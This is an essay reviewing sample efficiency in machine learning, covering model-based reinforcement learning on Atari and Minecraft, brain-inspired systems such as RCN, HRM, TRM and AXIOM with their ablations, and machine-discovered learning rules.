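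Psychologists found both faults, and neuroscientists supplied a theory of why brains replay experiences and the idea behind EWC. But engineers developed the methods in everyday use, which are retraining on mixed data, storing notes and updating in large batches. Retraining avoids forgetting by keeping the old data, and notes avoid it by leaving the weights unchanged. Large batches change the weights. According to Javed, they do less damage than updates from single examples, but most uses of a model supply only a single stream of data. Nobody has yet shown a large model that learns from one person's experience for years, as a child does, and keeps what it knew before.

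## Model-based reinforcement learning on Atari and Minecraft

The best-measured gains in sample efficiency come from programs that play video games, where engineers can track how much skill a program gains per minute of play. DeepMind's 2015 Atari program played each game for about 925 hours, and by 2021 another program did about as well after two hours. Much of that progress came from model-based RL, in which a program learns to predict the game and then plans or practises inside its predictions. These programs don't learn continually, because each one starts from nothing, learns a single game and stops.

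### Two hours of play

The usual test is Atari 100k, which Łukasz Kaiser and colleagues introduced in 2019. A program gets 100,000 steps in each of 26 games. At each step it chooses an action, which the game repeats for four frames, so it plays each game for 400,000 frames, or about 111 minutes at 60 frames a second. *Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023) reports that the professional tester who set the human scores had about the same time to practise.

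Some games count points in tens and others in tens of thousands, so researchers convert every result to a common scale:

human-normalised score = (program's score − random score) / (tester's score − random score)

Normalised Atari scores set random play at 0 and a human tester at 1. In Ms. Pac-Man, random play scores 307.3 and the tester scored 6,951.6. The program in *EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) scored 2,251, which gives a normalised score of (2,251 − 307.3) / (6,951.6 − 307.3), or about 0.29. Researchers still use the random-play and tester scores from DeepMind's 2015 work, as in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026).

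The choice of average matters a great deal. EfficientZero V2 has a mean normalised score of 2.43 over the 26 games but a median of 1.29, and it beat the tester in only 15 of them. In Breakout it scored 400 points against the tester's 30.5, a normalised score of 13.8. Breakout and the shooting game Demon Attack together account for more than a third of its total normalised score. Some researchers therefore prefer the *interquartile mean*, which averages only the middle half of the results.

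### Planning with a learned model

EfficientZero V2 descends from MuZero, which DeepMind built to play Go, chess, the Japanese board game shogi and 57 Atari games. MuZero's predecessor, AlphaZero, planned with the exact rules of each board game, but MuZero had to learn a substitute for the rules. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes the three parts it uses. The first turns the latest screens into a list of numbers, the *hidden state*. The second takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state. The third takes a hidden state and estimates which actions look promising and how much reward will follow in total, which is the value V of TD learning. By applying the second part repeatedly, MuZero can look several moves ahead without making those moves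 in the game.

MuZero uses this ability in a *tree search*. Each simulation starts from the present and follows moves that look good or that the search has seldom tried. It then adds one new hidden state to the tree and updates the estimates along the path. On Atari, MuZero ran 50 simulations per search. Suppose it can go left or right, the discount factor is 0.9, and its network currently favours right. The model predicts that going right brings a reward of 1 and then a state worth 2, for a total of 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. Going left brings no immediate reward but leads to a state worth 5, for a total of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. The search might therefore spend 40 of its 50 simulations on the left. MuZero then usually goes left and trains its network to choose left 80% of the time, so it improves its play by searching from a position it had already reached.

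MuZero trains its hidden states to predict only rewards, values and choices of action, not the picture on the screen, so they can leave out anything that doesn't affect the score. When Schrittwieser's team replaced this training with a model-free method on Ms. Pac-Man, the program learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score.

MuZero was not sample-efficient, however. Its record Atari scores took 20 billion frames per game, more than ten years of continuous play. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports that with only two hours of play per game, MuZero's mean human-normalized score was 0.56.

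Their own program, EfficientZero, made three changes to MuZero:

- After predicting the next hidden state, EfficientZero compares it with the hidden state it computes from the next real screen, and trains the two to agree. A reward is a single number and is often zero, whereas this comparison gives the model hundreds of numbers to learn from at every step.
- MuZero predicted the reward at each future step. In Pong, it is easy to see that a player who stands still will miss the ball but hard to say in which frame the point will be lost. EfficientZero predicts the total reward over the next few steps instead.
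- Stored games show how the program played when it was worse. For older games, EfficientZero uses fewer of the recorded rewards and estimates the rest with a new search by its current network.

EfficientZero had a mean human-normalized score of 1.94 and a median of 1.09, making it the first program to beat the human tester on both averages with so little play. Most of its gain came from comparing hidden states, which let it learn more from each frame. Without that comparison, the mean fell to 0.88, a much larger drop than from removing either of the other changes.

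EfficientZero V2 changed the search to sample a few actions, eight on Atari, try them briefly and concentrate on the better ones, so it needs only 16 simulations. It also replaces more of the old recorded rewards with values from fresh searches. These changes let it control simulated robots, whose joints can move by any amount, as well as play games with a few buttons. It did better than DreamerV3, another general-purpose program, on 50 of 66 tasks.

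### Practising in imagined futures

DreamerV3, described in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), uses its world model for practice instead of lookahead. It has three networks. The world model compresses each input into a hidden state, then predicts the next hidden state, the reward and whether the game will continue. Unlike MuZero's model, it also learns to reconstruct the original picture. An *actor* network chooses actions, and a *critic* network estimates the total reward to come.

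DreamerV3 trains its actor and critic on imagined experience. Starting from a real stored state, the world model and the actor generate about 16 further steps. The critic estimates the rewards that would follow those steps, and the actor learns to prefer actions that led to better results than the critic predicted. During real play, the actor chooses actions without searching ahead as MuZero does before each move, so DreamerV3 does nearly all its computation in training.

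DreamerV3 used the same settings on more than 150 tasks, from robot control to three-dimensional mazes, and did better than specialised programs. In the mazes it needed a tenth as much experience as strong earlier programs. Performance fell sharply when the researchers stopped the world model from learning through reconstruction, so most of DreamerV3's ability came from learning to describe and predict its inputs, not from rewards. Larger networks also needed less play to solve a task.

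DreamerV3's best-known result came from Minecraft, a game set in a randomly generated world. To get a diamond, a player has to collect wood, make tools from it, use them to collect stone and iron, and make better tools, with 12 items in all. DreamerV3 was rewarded only for obtaining these items and learned without human examples. Every trained agent found a diamond within 100 million steps, using one GPU for nine days. Several strong programs without a world model got as far as an iron pickaxe, but none found a diamond. OpenAI's earlier VPT program found diamonds, but it learned from recordings of human players and used 720 GPUs for nine days.

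At 20 steps a second, 100 million steps are about 1,400 hours of play. Hafner's team also used a version of the game with blocks that are easier to break. DreamerV3 therefore learned a hard task without help, but it used far more experience than a person needs.

Dreamer 4 learned to find diamonds in Minecraft without playing the game during training. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, started with 2,541 hours of Minecraft recorded by paid players, including every key press and mouse movement. Dreamer 4 first learned to predict the video, then to imitate the players and predict rewards. Finally it practised inside its own predictions, where the researchers discouraged it from straying far from human-like play. During the tests, it got each goal from a fixed list of prompts. In 1,000 one-hour games, it found a diamond in 0.7% and made an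 iron pickaxe in 29%. Google's vision-language model Gemma 3, trained further to imitate the recordings, made the pickaxe in 11%.

Dreamer 4 learned from 2,541 hours of video, about a hundredth of the 270,000 hours VPT used, but more experience than DreamerV3 had. Its advance is that it can learn mostly from video with no record of the player's actions. When the researchers hid the key presses and mouse movements for all but 100 of the hours, the model still predicted the effects of actions nearly as well. Such video is plentiful, and a robot that can learn from it needs less trial and error of its own. Dreamer 4 has 2 billion parameters, and Hafner's team trained models of that size on 256 to 1,024 of Google's AI chips.

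### How much the world model contributes

BBF, a program built by Schwarzer and colleagues, learns a value for each action from TD errors and replay, much as DeepMind's 2015 program did, and does not plan or practise inside a model. It uses a 15-layer convolutional network four times wider than usual and trains on each stored moment about 256 times, compared with about eight in the 2015 program. That much repetition would normally make the network overfit to its earliest experience, so every 40,000 updates BBF resets its last layers, moves the others halfway towards random values, and relearns from its stored experience. The resets are meant to keep the network able to learn, which is also the aim of continual backpropagation, a gentler method.

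BBF also first optimizes mostly for rewards in the next 30 steps or so, then gradually extends this horizon to about 300. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, ranks the larger network as the most important of BBF's changes, followed by the extra training and then the resets.

The table gives the scores that Wang and colleagues list for two hours of play.

| Program | How it uses a world model | Mean | Median |
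|---|---|---|---|
| SimPLe (2019) | Practice | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| MuZero (2019) | Planning | 0.56 | 0.23 |
| EfficientZero (2021) | Planning | 1.94 | 1.09 |
| DreamerV3 (2023) | Practice | 1.12 | 0.49 |
| BBF (2023) | Neither | 2.25 | 0.92 |
| EfficientZero V2 (2024) | Planning | 2.43 | 1.29 |

On Atari, planning adds something but is not the main source of the gain. BBF's mean score was twice DreamerV3's, and it took ten hours on half a GPU and one processor core. EfficientZero needed 8.5 hours on four GPUs and about 512 cores. The comparison between EfficientZero and DreamerV3 is not quite even, since Hafner and colleagues say EfficientZero gained from resetting levels early, which gave it more varied experience.

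However, BBF does learn to predict its own representation of future screens as it trains, and its performance fell substantially when Schwarzer and colleagues removed this task. EfficientZero's comparison of hidden states is almost the same task. The best programs are all trained to predict what comes next, whether or not they use the predictions to plan.

World models matter more outside Atari. In tests of controlling simulated robots from camera images, EfficientZero V2 averaged 726 points out of 1,000 and DreamerV3 499, while two model-free programs averaged 437 and 410. The model-free programs were older than BBF, though, and less heavily tuned.

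In 2026, researchers were still measuring new programs against BBF and DreamerV3. In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026) trained five copies of BBF together and averaged their predictions to reduce noise. On a less compute-intensive training schedule than BBF's best, the ensemble raised the interquartile mean from 0.84 to 0.96 and used about eight times as much computation. A single BBF network of about the same total size scored 0.72 and used 14 times as much. *NASDAQ* (2026) describes a program that adds prediction of the game's dynamics to a model-free learner. It beat DreamerV3 in Alien and Asterix but scored 4,880 to DreamerV3's 20,300 in the tank game Battle Zone.

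### Dyna and cognitive maps

Hafner and colleagues credit the idea behind Dreamer partly to Dyna, which Richard Sutton published in 1990 and 1991. A Dyna program acts, learns from the result and records it in a model. Before acting again, it picks several remembered situations and learns from what the model predicts there, as if it had really played them. Without these imagined steps, a program in Sutton and Barto's textbook takes about 25 attempts to find the best route through a small maze. With five imagined steps for each real one it takes about five attempts, and with 50 it takes three.

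Psychologists had a related idea much earlier. In 1930 Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik let rats wander through a maze for ten days without food. Once food appeared, the rats almost immediately did as well as others that had found food there from the start. They must have learned the layout without any reward, and Tolman later called this knowledge a *cognitive map*. Sutton and Barto write in the textbook that such experiments strongly influenced their view of planning. So if neuroscience includes psychology, it has a fair claim on Dyna by the priority test.

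Brain measurements deserve much less credit for these algorithms. In 1971 John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky reported cells in the rat hippocampus that fire when the animal is in a particular place, which suggested where a cognitive map might lie. The recordings did not show how to learn a map from a television picture or how to train an actor inside it, and engineers took another three decades after Dyna to solve those problems. EfficientZero's most important change came from engineering work on recognising images without labels.

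Engineers also had their own reasons to plan with models. Chess programs were searching ahead in the 1950s, and control engineers used equations to predict how a machine would respond. Schrittwieser and colleagues describe MuZero as a successor to programs for checkers, chess and Go, and their account of earlier work mentions no brain research. Demis Hassabis, a co-author, had reported in 2007 that people with a damaged hippocampus struggle to imagine new experiences. That may have made DeepMind more confident that imagination was worth building, but MuZero's search method came from Go programs. By the timing test, model-based RL would probably have appeared at about the same time without any recordings from brains.

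### Rare rewards and small worlds

In Private Eye, the player is a detective who collects clues and returns stolen goods. EfficientZero V2 scored 100 points, barely more than random play, while the human tester scored 69,571. In Seaquest, where a submarine rescues divers, it scored 1,974 against the tester's 42,055. In Freeway, the player earns a point only when a chicken reaches the far side of a busy road. Random play, EfficientZero V2 and DreamerV3 all scored 0, although BBF scored 25.5 and the tester 29.6. A world model can help a program reach rewards it has seen, but a program that never comes across a reward has nothing to plan towards. People do better partly because they guess a game's goal from its characters.

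The test also leaves out the hardest games. Feigenbaum and colleagues note that its 26 games need neither advanced exploration nor memory. Schwarzer and colleagues found that the other 29 games they tried were significantly harder, and that no program had reached the tester's level in all 26 without far more than two hours of data. In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 beat the tester in all 57 games of a larger set. It rewarded itself for finding anything new, but it needed nearly 80 billion frames. A 2022 successor needed 390 million, still about 1,800 hours per game. *Optimistic World Models* (2026) presents versions of DreamerV3 and STORM, another world-model program, that explore more efficiently.

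Most of these programs also learn each game separately, whereas a person who has played one shooting game learns the next one faster. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) describes one model that learned all 26 Atari games together. Its average score was 1.10, against 1.14 for STORM with the usual separate training. Sharing made the model about half as large, but what it learned from each game did not help it enough on the others to raise its score.

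Even Minecraft is much simpler than a kitchen or an office. People tried 16 small tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, in Dreamer 4's simulated Minecraft and completed 14. But the model's memory covers only the last 9.6 seconds, and objects in the player's inventory sometimes change for no reason.

### Whether imagined play counts as experience

Sample efficiency on Atari counts only the steps a program takes in the real game, whereas Byrnes would count imagined play too when comparing machines with brains, as in his example of AlphaZero's 40 million games. (The figure fits chess. For Go, Ye and colleagues give 21 million games, which would take a professional 11,500 years at five a day.)

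For each real step, EfficientZero V2 trains on 256 stored moments and re-examines each with a search of 16 imagined moves, or about 4,100 imagined moves in all. If those moves count as play, its 111 minutes of real play become roughly 7,600 hours. DeepMind's 2015 program played for 925 hours and used each moment eight times, which comes to 7,400 hours. The two programs reached similar mean scores, 2.43 and 2.20. By this rough count, the newer program learned no more from each moment it processed than the older one, and it needed less real play because it did more calculation for each real step.

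BBF did make progress by the same count. It uses each moment 256 times, which adds up to about 470 hours, a sixteenth of the 2015 total, and its mean score is 2.25. Its network is much larger, so each use takes more computation, but BBF shows that engineers can get more out of each use as well as increase the number of uses.

People can also replay their experiences, possibly faster than they lived them. Recordings from sleeping rats show the hippocampus replaying a run about 20 times faster than the animal made it. If a person did this for all eight hours of sleep every night, it would add 160 hours of replay to 16 waking hours, or ten times as much, while EfficientZero V2 adds thousands of times as much. When a reader asked Byrnes whether people might run unconscious simulations much faster than that, he did not find it plausible. If he is right, the amount of imagined experience cannot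 explain why people learn from so little real experience, and the explanation must be better priors or a better way of learning from each moment. A person's imagination may also skip details, going straight from "drive to the airport" to "park", whereas these programs imagine one button press at a time.

Those who think known methods can close much of the gap reply that real experience is the scarce resource. A robot breaks things while it learns, and a doctor cannot try every treatment on a patient. Wang and colleagues cite a robot hand that needed nearly 100 million interactions to learn to turn objects of different shapes. Anyone facing such a problem would willingly run 4,000 imagined attempts to avoid one real one, whatever this implies about brains.

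Driving would be a good test of this reply. The writer Byrnes was answering gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied real driving. Byrnes doubts it. Waymo and Tesla already train their systems in learned simulators, and Waymo's systems have driven billions of simulated miles, so the lack of a world model cannot explain why those systems still need so much data.

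Companies that build language models have mostly not used these methods. They train their models by trial and error on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check each answer. Running a program to see whether it works usually takes less compute than predicting the result with a neural network, so the companies have had little reason to train a world model for these tasks.

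## Brain-inspired systems compared with ordinary machine learning

Most of the engineers who reduced the amount of experience that Atari programs need were not trying to copy the brain. Three of the teams that did try reported that their systems learn from far fewer examples than standard networks do. The Recursive Cortical Network reads distorted letters, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model solves puzzles, and AXIOM plays simple video games. All three learn from little data, but their efficiency may not come from the ideas they borrowed from the brain. Researchers can test this with an *ablation*, in which they remove the borrowed part and measure how much worse the system performs, or by giving an ordinary program the same data and seeing whether it does as well.

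### Reading distorted letters

Websites used to ask visitors to type out a CAPTCHA, a row of warped, crowded letters that people could read but programs could not. In 2013 Vicarious, a California company co-founded by the engineer Dileep George, announced a program that could read CAPTCHAs. *A generative model for vision that trains with high data efficiency* (George, Lehrach and colleagues, 2017) gave the details in *Science*.

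The Recursive Cortical Network (RCN) models how an image of a letter is produced, treating the letter as an outline filled with a surface in front of a background. The outline consists of short pieces of contour that can each shift a little. Sideways connections make neighbouring pieces shift together, so a slanted or stretched A still counts as an A, but a scatter of loose strokes does not. To read a CAPTCHA, RCN searches for the set of letters that best explains the edges in the image. Each part of the model repeatedly updates its estimate using those of connected parts, until the edges are assigned to particular letters. RCN needs training only on single letters because it can combine them.

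Several of these parts are based on specific findings about the brain. Vicarious's *Common Sense, Cortex, and CAPTCHA* (2017) cites recordings from monkeys suggesting that the visual cortex processes boundaries and surfaces separately, and a 1989 study of the sideways connections in the cat's visual cortex. RCN therefore does better on the design test than most AI systems. But Vicarious called the borrowed parts "scaffolding" and assumed that evolution had built something similar into the cortex. These parts are priors about what objects look like, not a learning algorithm. In an interview for Ideastream's *AI Model Fundamentally Cracks CAPTCHAs, Scientists Say* (2017), George likewise said that the brain makes assumptions about the visual world that deep networks do not.

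RCN read 66.6% of a set of CAPTCHAs from Google's reCAPTCHA, 64.4% from BotDetect, and about 57% from both Yahoo and PayPal. Security experts consider a type of CAPTCHA useless once programs can read 1% of its examples. The reported 300-fold saving in data comes from a different task, reading words in photographs, where RCN beat deep networks trained on about 300 times as much data. Vicarious also found that a convolutional network trained on CAPTCHAs did much worse when the letters were slightly further apart, while RCN still worked.

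A year later, Yousef, Hussain and Mohammed (2018), in *Accurate, Data-Efficient, Unconstrained Text Recognition with Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained an ordinary convolutional network on the same 500 reCAPTCHA images, and it beat RCN by about 10 percentage points. When they also stretched and warped the training images at random, the lead grew to more than 20 points, and the network passed the estimated human score. Warping teaches the network some of what RCN's scaffolding builds in, such as that a stretched A is still an A, but a programmer can warp images without studying the cortex.

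That result shows that a network can learn to read these images from 500 examples without the particular ideas RCN borrowed from the brain. It does not show that ideas from the brain were useless, because convolutional networks build in an older assumption that came from Hubel and Wiesel's experiments on cats. It also doesn't settle how well the new network would cope with unfamiliar spacing.

RCN did not spread widely, even though Vicarious released its code. Its best-known use, solving captchas, was already disappearing because many websites had moved on to other tests, as Live Science's *Robot Cracks Captchas in Minutes* noted at the time. RCN may also have needed too much computation. *Hierarchical compositional feature learning* (2016) describes a related Vicarious program that took about 17 hours on one processor and 150 gigabytes of memory to learn from 400 pictures of digits. Researchers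 who wanted to recognise objects in photographs could usually collect more photographs, so they had little reason to adopt a complicated model built around outlines. Alphabet's robotics company Intrinsic later bought Vicarious, and George now works at Astera.

### A fast module and a slow one

In June 2025 Sapient Intelligence, a company in Singapore, released a small puzzle-solving network. The accompanying paper, *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li et al., 2025), names three principles taken from the brain. Higher areas of the cortex build more abstract descriptions than lower areas, the higher areas work more slowly, and feedback connections let the brain refine an answer over time.

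Their Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) has two modules, each with its own list of numbers that serves as its working state. The fast module updates its state from the puzzle and both states. The slow module then updates its own:

fast state ← F(fast state, slow state, puzzle)

slow state ← S(slow state, fast state)

In the experiments, HRM's two modules updated in the order fast, fast, slow, fast, fast, slow. HRM then read a draft answer off the slow module's state. Both modules are made of ordinary transformer layers, and Wang and colleagues say that these modules do not correspond to particular brain rhythms.

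HRM can repeat this whole sequence up to 16 times in an outer loop, with each new round starting from the states the previous one left. During training, the program compares each round's draft answer with the correct answer and adjusts the weights before the next round. A learned signal determines when to move on to another puzzle.

HRM has 27 million parameters and started from random weights. Its main test was ARC-AGI-1, in which the solver sees two or three pairs of coloured grids, works out the change within each pair, and applies it to a new grid. After training on about 1,000 puzzles, HRM solved 40.3%. OpenAI's o3-mini, a language model trained on a large share of the internet, solved 34.5%. A transformer of HRM's size, trained on the same puzzles but without the loop, solved 21%.

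After training on 1,000 examples, HRM solved 55% of very hard Sudoku puzzles, while the transformer solved none. Wang and colleagues wrote that HRM solved them almost perfectly after 1,000 examples, but that result came from a training set of 3.8 million puzzles.

### What the ablation found

ARC Prize, which runs the ARC tests, examined which parts of HRM accounted for its performance. It confirmed that the model was good for its size, with 32% on hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that ARC Prize researchers then replaced the two modules with a plain transformer of the same size and kept everything else, including the outer loop. The transformer scored within about 5 points of HRM. Wang and colleagues had compared HRM with a transformer that lacked the loop, so they credited the brain-like design with what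 the loop had contributed.

Allowing one round of refinement in training added 13 points, and allowing eight rounds doubled the score. Most of this benefit came from training. A model trained with up to 16 rounds scored over 15 points higher than one trained with a single round, even when both had to answer in one round.

When HRM answers a puzzle, it gets the new grid and an identification number for the puzzle, but not the example pairs. It has to learn during training what the number stands for, so its training set included the example pairs, though not the answers, of the 400 test puzzles. When ARC Prize trained HRM on those 400 puzzles alone, without the other 560, it still scored 31%. So most of its ability came from examples that a person would also see, but HRM trained on up to 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle, with the colours swapped or the grid rotated. It also has to train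 again before it can attempt a puzzle outside its training set.

ARC Prize reports a score comparable to HRM's for CompressARC, a method by Isaac Liao and colleagues that isn't inspired by the brain. It trains a new network on each puzzle, using no other data, and solves between 20% and 34% of ARC-AGI-1. If the aim is to learn from as few examples as possible, that is at least as impressive as HRM's result.

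Wang and colleagues also supported the brain connection by measuring how many independent directions the activity in each module varied along. In the trained model, the number was about 90 for the slow module and about 30 for the fast one, a ratio of 3. The corresponding ratio between higher and lower areas of the mouse cortex is about 2.25. An untrained HRM showed almost no difference between modules, so the pattern came from learning. Gershman finds this sort of convergence encouraging. But Wang and colleagues acknowledged that the evidence is only correlational, and since a transformer without the two modules scores nearly as well, the resemblance to mouse cortex can explain little of HRM's success.

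### The same idea without the biology

In *Less is More* (2025), Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung's Montreal laboratory found the biological arguments for the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) more confusing than helpful. She describes HRM's slow state as the current draft answer and its fast state as rough notes, which don't require a hierarchy. Her Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) uses one two-layer network that revises the notes six times, then revises the answer, and repeats.

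With 7 million parameters, TRM solved 44.6% of ARC-AGI-1 against HRM's 40.3%, and 7.8% of ARC-AGI-2 against 5.0%. On large mazes it scored 85.3% against 74.5%. On Sudoku, again with 1,000 training puzzles, a version that replaced attention with a simpler layer scored 87.4% against 55%. (TRM with attention scored 74.7%.) Jolicoeur-Martineau then put some of HRM's features back, one at a time:

| Change to the Tiny Recursive Model | Sudoku puzzles solved |
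|---|---|
| None | 87.4% |
| Separate networks for notes and answer, as in HRM | 82.4% |
| Four layers instead of two, with half as many revisions | 79.5% |
| Six sets of notes instead of one | 77.6% |
| Error signal passes back through only the last two steps, as in HRM | 56.5% |

The result in the last row weakens the biological argument most. Wang and colleagues had limited the error signal to the last two steps, partly to save memory and partly because the brain probably cannot send errors back through a long record of its own activity. Sending the signal back through all seven steps raised the score by 31 points and made the inner revisions much more valuable than in HRM, where ARC Prize found they helped little.

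Other groups have reached similar conclusions. Researchers in the Poggio Lab at MIT replaced HRM's two modules with a single stack of the same total depth and found that it performed similarly on Sudoku. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) likewise attributes HRM's gains largely to repetition rather than hierarchy. TRM won first prize for papers in the ARC Prize contest, according to the contest's technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

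Defenders of HRM can fairly reply that feedback was one of the three principles it took from the brain, and that Wang and colleagues also linked its outer loop to brain rhythms that affect when learning occurs. This doesn't help HRM much on the priority test. ARC Prize points out that the Universal Transformer, an earlier machine-learning design, already had both a refinement loop and a learned rule for stopping. HRM deserves more credit on the timing test. Jolicoeur-Martineau arrived at TRM by simplifying HRM, so this useful program probably appeared sooner because of a doubtful theory about the brain.

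TRM falls short of human-like learning in the same ways as HRM. According to *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025), its accuracy falls to zero if it gets the wrong identification number, and nearly 11 points of its score come from a vote over 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) explains that a small network can still need a lot of computation, because reusing the same layers reduces the number of parameters but leaves most of the computation in place. Large language models also passed these small networks quickly. Grok 4 had already solved 66.7% of ARC-AGI-1 when TRM appeared, though it had learned from far more text. Work on the small networks continues, and in November 2026 *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) removed more parts from the design.

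### Active inference and objects

The neuroscientist Karl Friston developed *active inference*, a theory of the brain. It holds that the brain constantly predicts what it will sense, and that perceiving and acting both serve to reduce surprise. According to the theory, people and other animals sometimes act because they expect to learn something, as when someone opens an unlabelled box. *AXIOM* (Heins, Van de Maele and colleagues, 2025), which Friston co-authored, presents a game-playing program of the same name from the company VERSES as an application of the theory.

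AXIOM divides the screen into objects and describes each one by its position, speed, colour and size. It keeps a library of simple motions, such as falling or sliding, each a linear formula for an object's next position. A ball at height 10 that falls by 2 per frame will be at 8, then 6. If it reaches the paddle, a different formula applies and the ball rises by 2 per frame. AXIOM learns which formula applies from the type of the nearest object, the distance to it and the player's action.

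AXIOM adds a new entry to its library when something happens that the existing entries cannot explain. Every 500 frames it tries to merge similar entries, so after losing the ball at several places along the bottom of the screen, it can treat the whole bottom edge as dangerous. It learns from each frame once, without replay or backpropagation. To choose an action, it simulates many possible futures and scores each by its expected reward plus its expected information gain.

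VERSES compared AXIOM with BBF and DreamerV3 on ten simple games of its own, with 10,000 steps of play per game, a tenth of what Atari 100k allows. AXIOM did far better than both in four games. In Hunt, for example, it scored 206, while BBF scored 4 and DreamerV3 scored 6. But in Cross, AXIOM scored −68 and DreamerV3 −27, and in Drive AXIOM came last of the three. These results, from a table by Heins and colleagues, contradict their statement that AXIOM matched or beat both systems in every game.

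The same table includes versions of AXIOM with one part changed. Adding up the average scores for the ten games gives a rough comparison, though it counts high-scoring games more heavily:

| Program | Total over ten games |
|---|---|
| BBF | 15 |
| DreamerV3 | 21 |
| AXIOM | 712 |
| AXIOM that does not merge similar entries | 371 |
| AXIOM that ignores information gain | 849 |
| AXIOM with the distance at which objects interact set by hand | 935 |

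Information seeking is the part of AXIOM most characteristic of active inference, but removing it raised the average score in eight of the ten games. Some of those differences are small enough to be chance, and information seeking clearly helped in Bounce. In games such as Gold, however, it drew the program towards situations that were informative but lowered its score. AXIOM did better in nine games when the researchers gave it the distance within which two objects affect each other, tuned for each game.

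These results suggest that AXIOM owes most of its advantage to its assumptions about objects and to the merging of similar cases. Nobody has tested this directly by removing those assumptions or by giving BBF the list of objects that AXIOM extracts. The games also suit the assumptions, because every object is a single colour and moves along a smooth path. VERSES explained that Atari's quirks force researchers to abandon or patch object-based assumptions, so it designed games with more regular rules. *Natural Building Blocks for Structured World Models* (2025) describes AXIOM's assumptions as fitting the kind of motion found in arcade games.

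Such assumptions work without any theory of the brain, as EMPA showed in 2021 with block games and a similar list of concepts. Heins and colleagues also took their assumptions from research on what infants understand about objects, and their motion library comes from a 1990s statistical method. Under the priority test, the credit goes mainly to psychology and statistics.

VERSES (2025) announced in a press release that AXIOM was up to 60% better than DreamerV3 and learned 39 times faster, and that a third party had validated the result. Deshpande, Chauhan and Agrawal (2025) did reproduce the scores in *Verses' AXIOM*, although Agrawal worked for VERSES. They found that AXIOM's total computing time per step was about half of DreamerV3's in most games, and that DreamerV3 was ahead in Cross, Drive and Impact. They did not rerun BBF, which takes less time per step than AXIOM when AXIOM's planning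 is included. They also did not examine which part of AXIOM made it efficient.

Heins and colleagues acknowledge that they engineered AXIOM's core assumptions instead of having it discover them. They hope later versions will infer such assumptions from data, so that the approach can move on to Atari and Minecraft. A program that inferred them from a child's amount of experience would be much closer to the algorithm Byrnes has in mind.

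## Learning rules found by machine search

People wrote the learning rule of every program described so far, whether they took their ideas from the cortex, from chess or from statistics. In machine search, a computer searches for the rule instead. Evolution is the precedent, since it shaped how animals learn within a lifetime without any understanding of learning.

### Learning to learn

Learning to learn, or *meta-learning*, uses two loops. In the inner loop, a learner improves with experience by following a rule. The outer loop measures how well the learner has done by the end, adjusts the rule, and starts a new learner from scratch with the new rule.

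Suppose a program has to guess a number whose true value is 1. It starts at 0 and makes two corrections, each removing a fraction s of its error, so its remaining error is (1 − s)². If s is 0.5, the error is 0.25. The slope of the error there is −2(1 − s) = −1, so raising s by 0.1 should cut the error by about 0.1. The actual cut is 0.09, to 0.16. The outer loop therefore raises s, runs the program again and recalculates the slope. With noisy examples it would settle on an s below 1, because a program that corrects its whole error each time copies the latest example, including its noise.

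Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, replaced s with the weights of a neural network, η, and replaced the error with reward:

best rule = the η that maximises the average of G over many games and many untrained agents

Here G is the reward an agent earns after training under the rule η. At each step of a game, the rule takes as input the reward, whether the game has ended, the discount factor, the probability the agent gave its chosen action, and 30 numbers that the agent produces for the current situation and the next. Nobody decided in advance what these numbers should mean. The rule then outputs how far to raise or lower the action's probability and what the 30 numbers should have been.

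The DeepMind team ran the search only on toy problems, such as small grids with objects to collect. The 30 numbers became large near rewards, and the large values spread to neighbouring squares, much as values do in TD learning. When the team replaced the 30 numbers with ordinary TD values, agents learned much worse. The discovered rule also trained agents to play Atari games passably, though the search had not used any Atari games.

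*Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues, 2021) describes a different kind of search, which arrived at TD learning itself. The search made random changes to small programs that calculate an agent's error and kept the programs that taught agents best. According to Google Research's blog post of the same name, good candidates appeared after 20,000 to 50,000 changes, which took about three days on ordinary processors. When the search started from DQN, the algorithm behind DeepMind's 2015 Atari program, it found two variants that resembled methods people had recently invented to prevent overestimated values.

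These searches suggest that TD learning did not depend on experiments with rats, but they were less independent than they look, because people who already knew TD learning chose what the searches had to work with. The inputs to the 2020 rule included the reward, the discount factor and the predictions for the current and next situations, which are all the terms of the TD error. Co-Reyes and colleagues likewise searched only among agents that learn values.

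### The rule that DeepMind discovered

Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) scaled up the idea in *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, published in *Nature*. Their rule, DiscoRL, is again a neural network that starts with random weights. It sets targets for an agent's actions and for extra predictions with no fixed meaning. Hundreds of agents trained in parallel with the same rule, each in its own game. The outer loop calculated how a small change to the rule would have affected their rewards.

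The search did not have to discover the whole algorithm. Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, examined the released rule and described an output for ordinary values, which the agent trains on TD errors. The 2025 team had therefore built in the concept of value, which the 2020 search had discovered. The store of past experience that agents replay is also outside the rule. The search still found something new, because the free predictions came to reflect upcoming large rewards and how undecided the agent would soon be about its actions.

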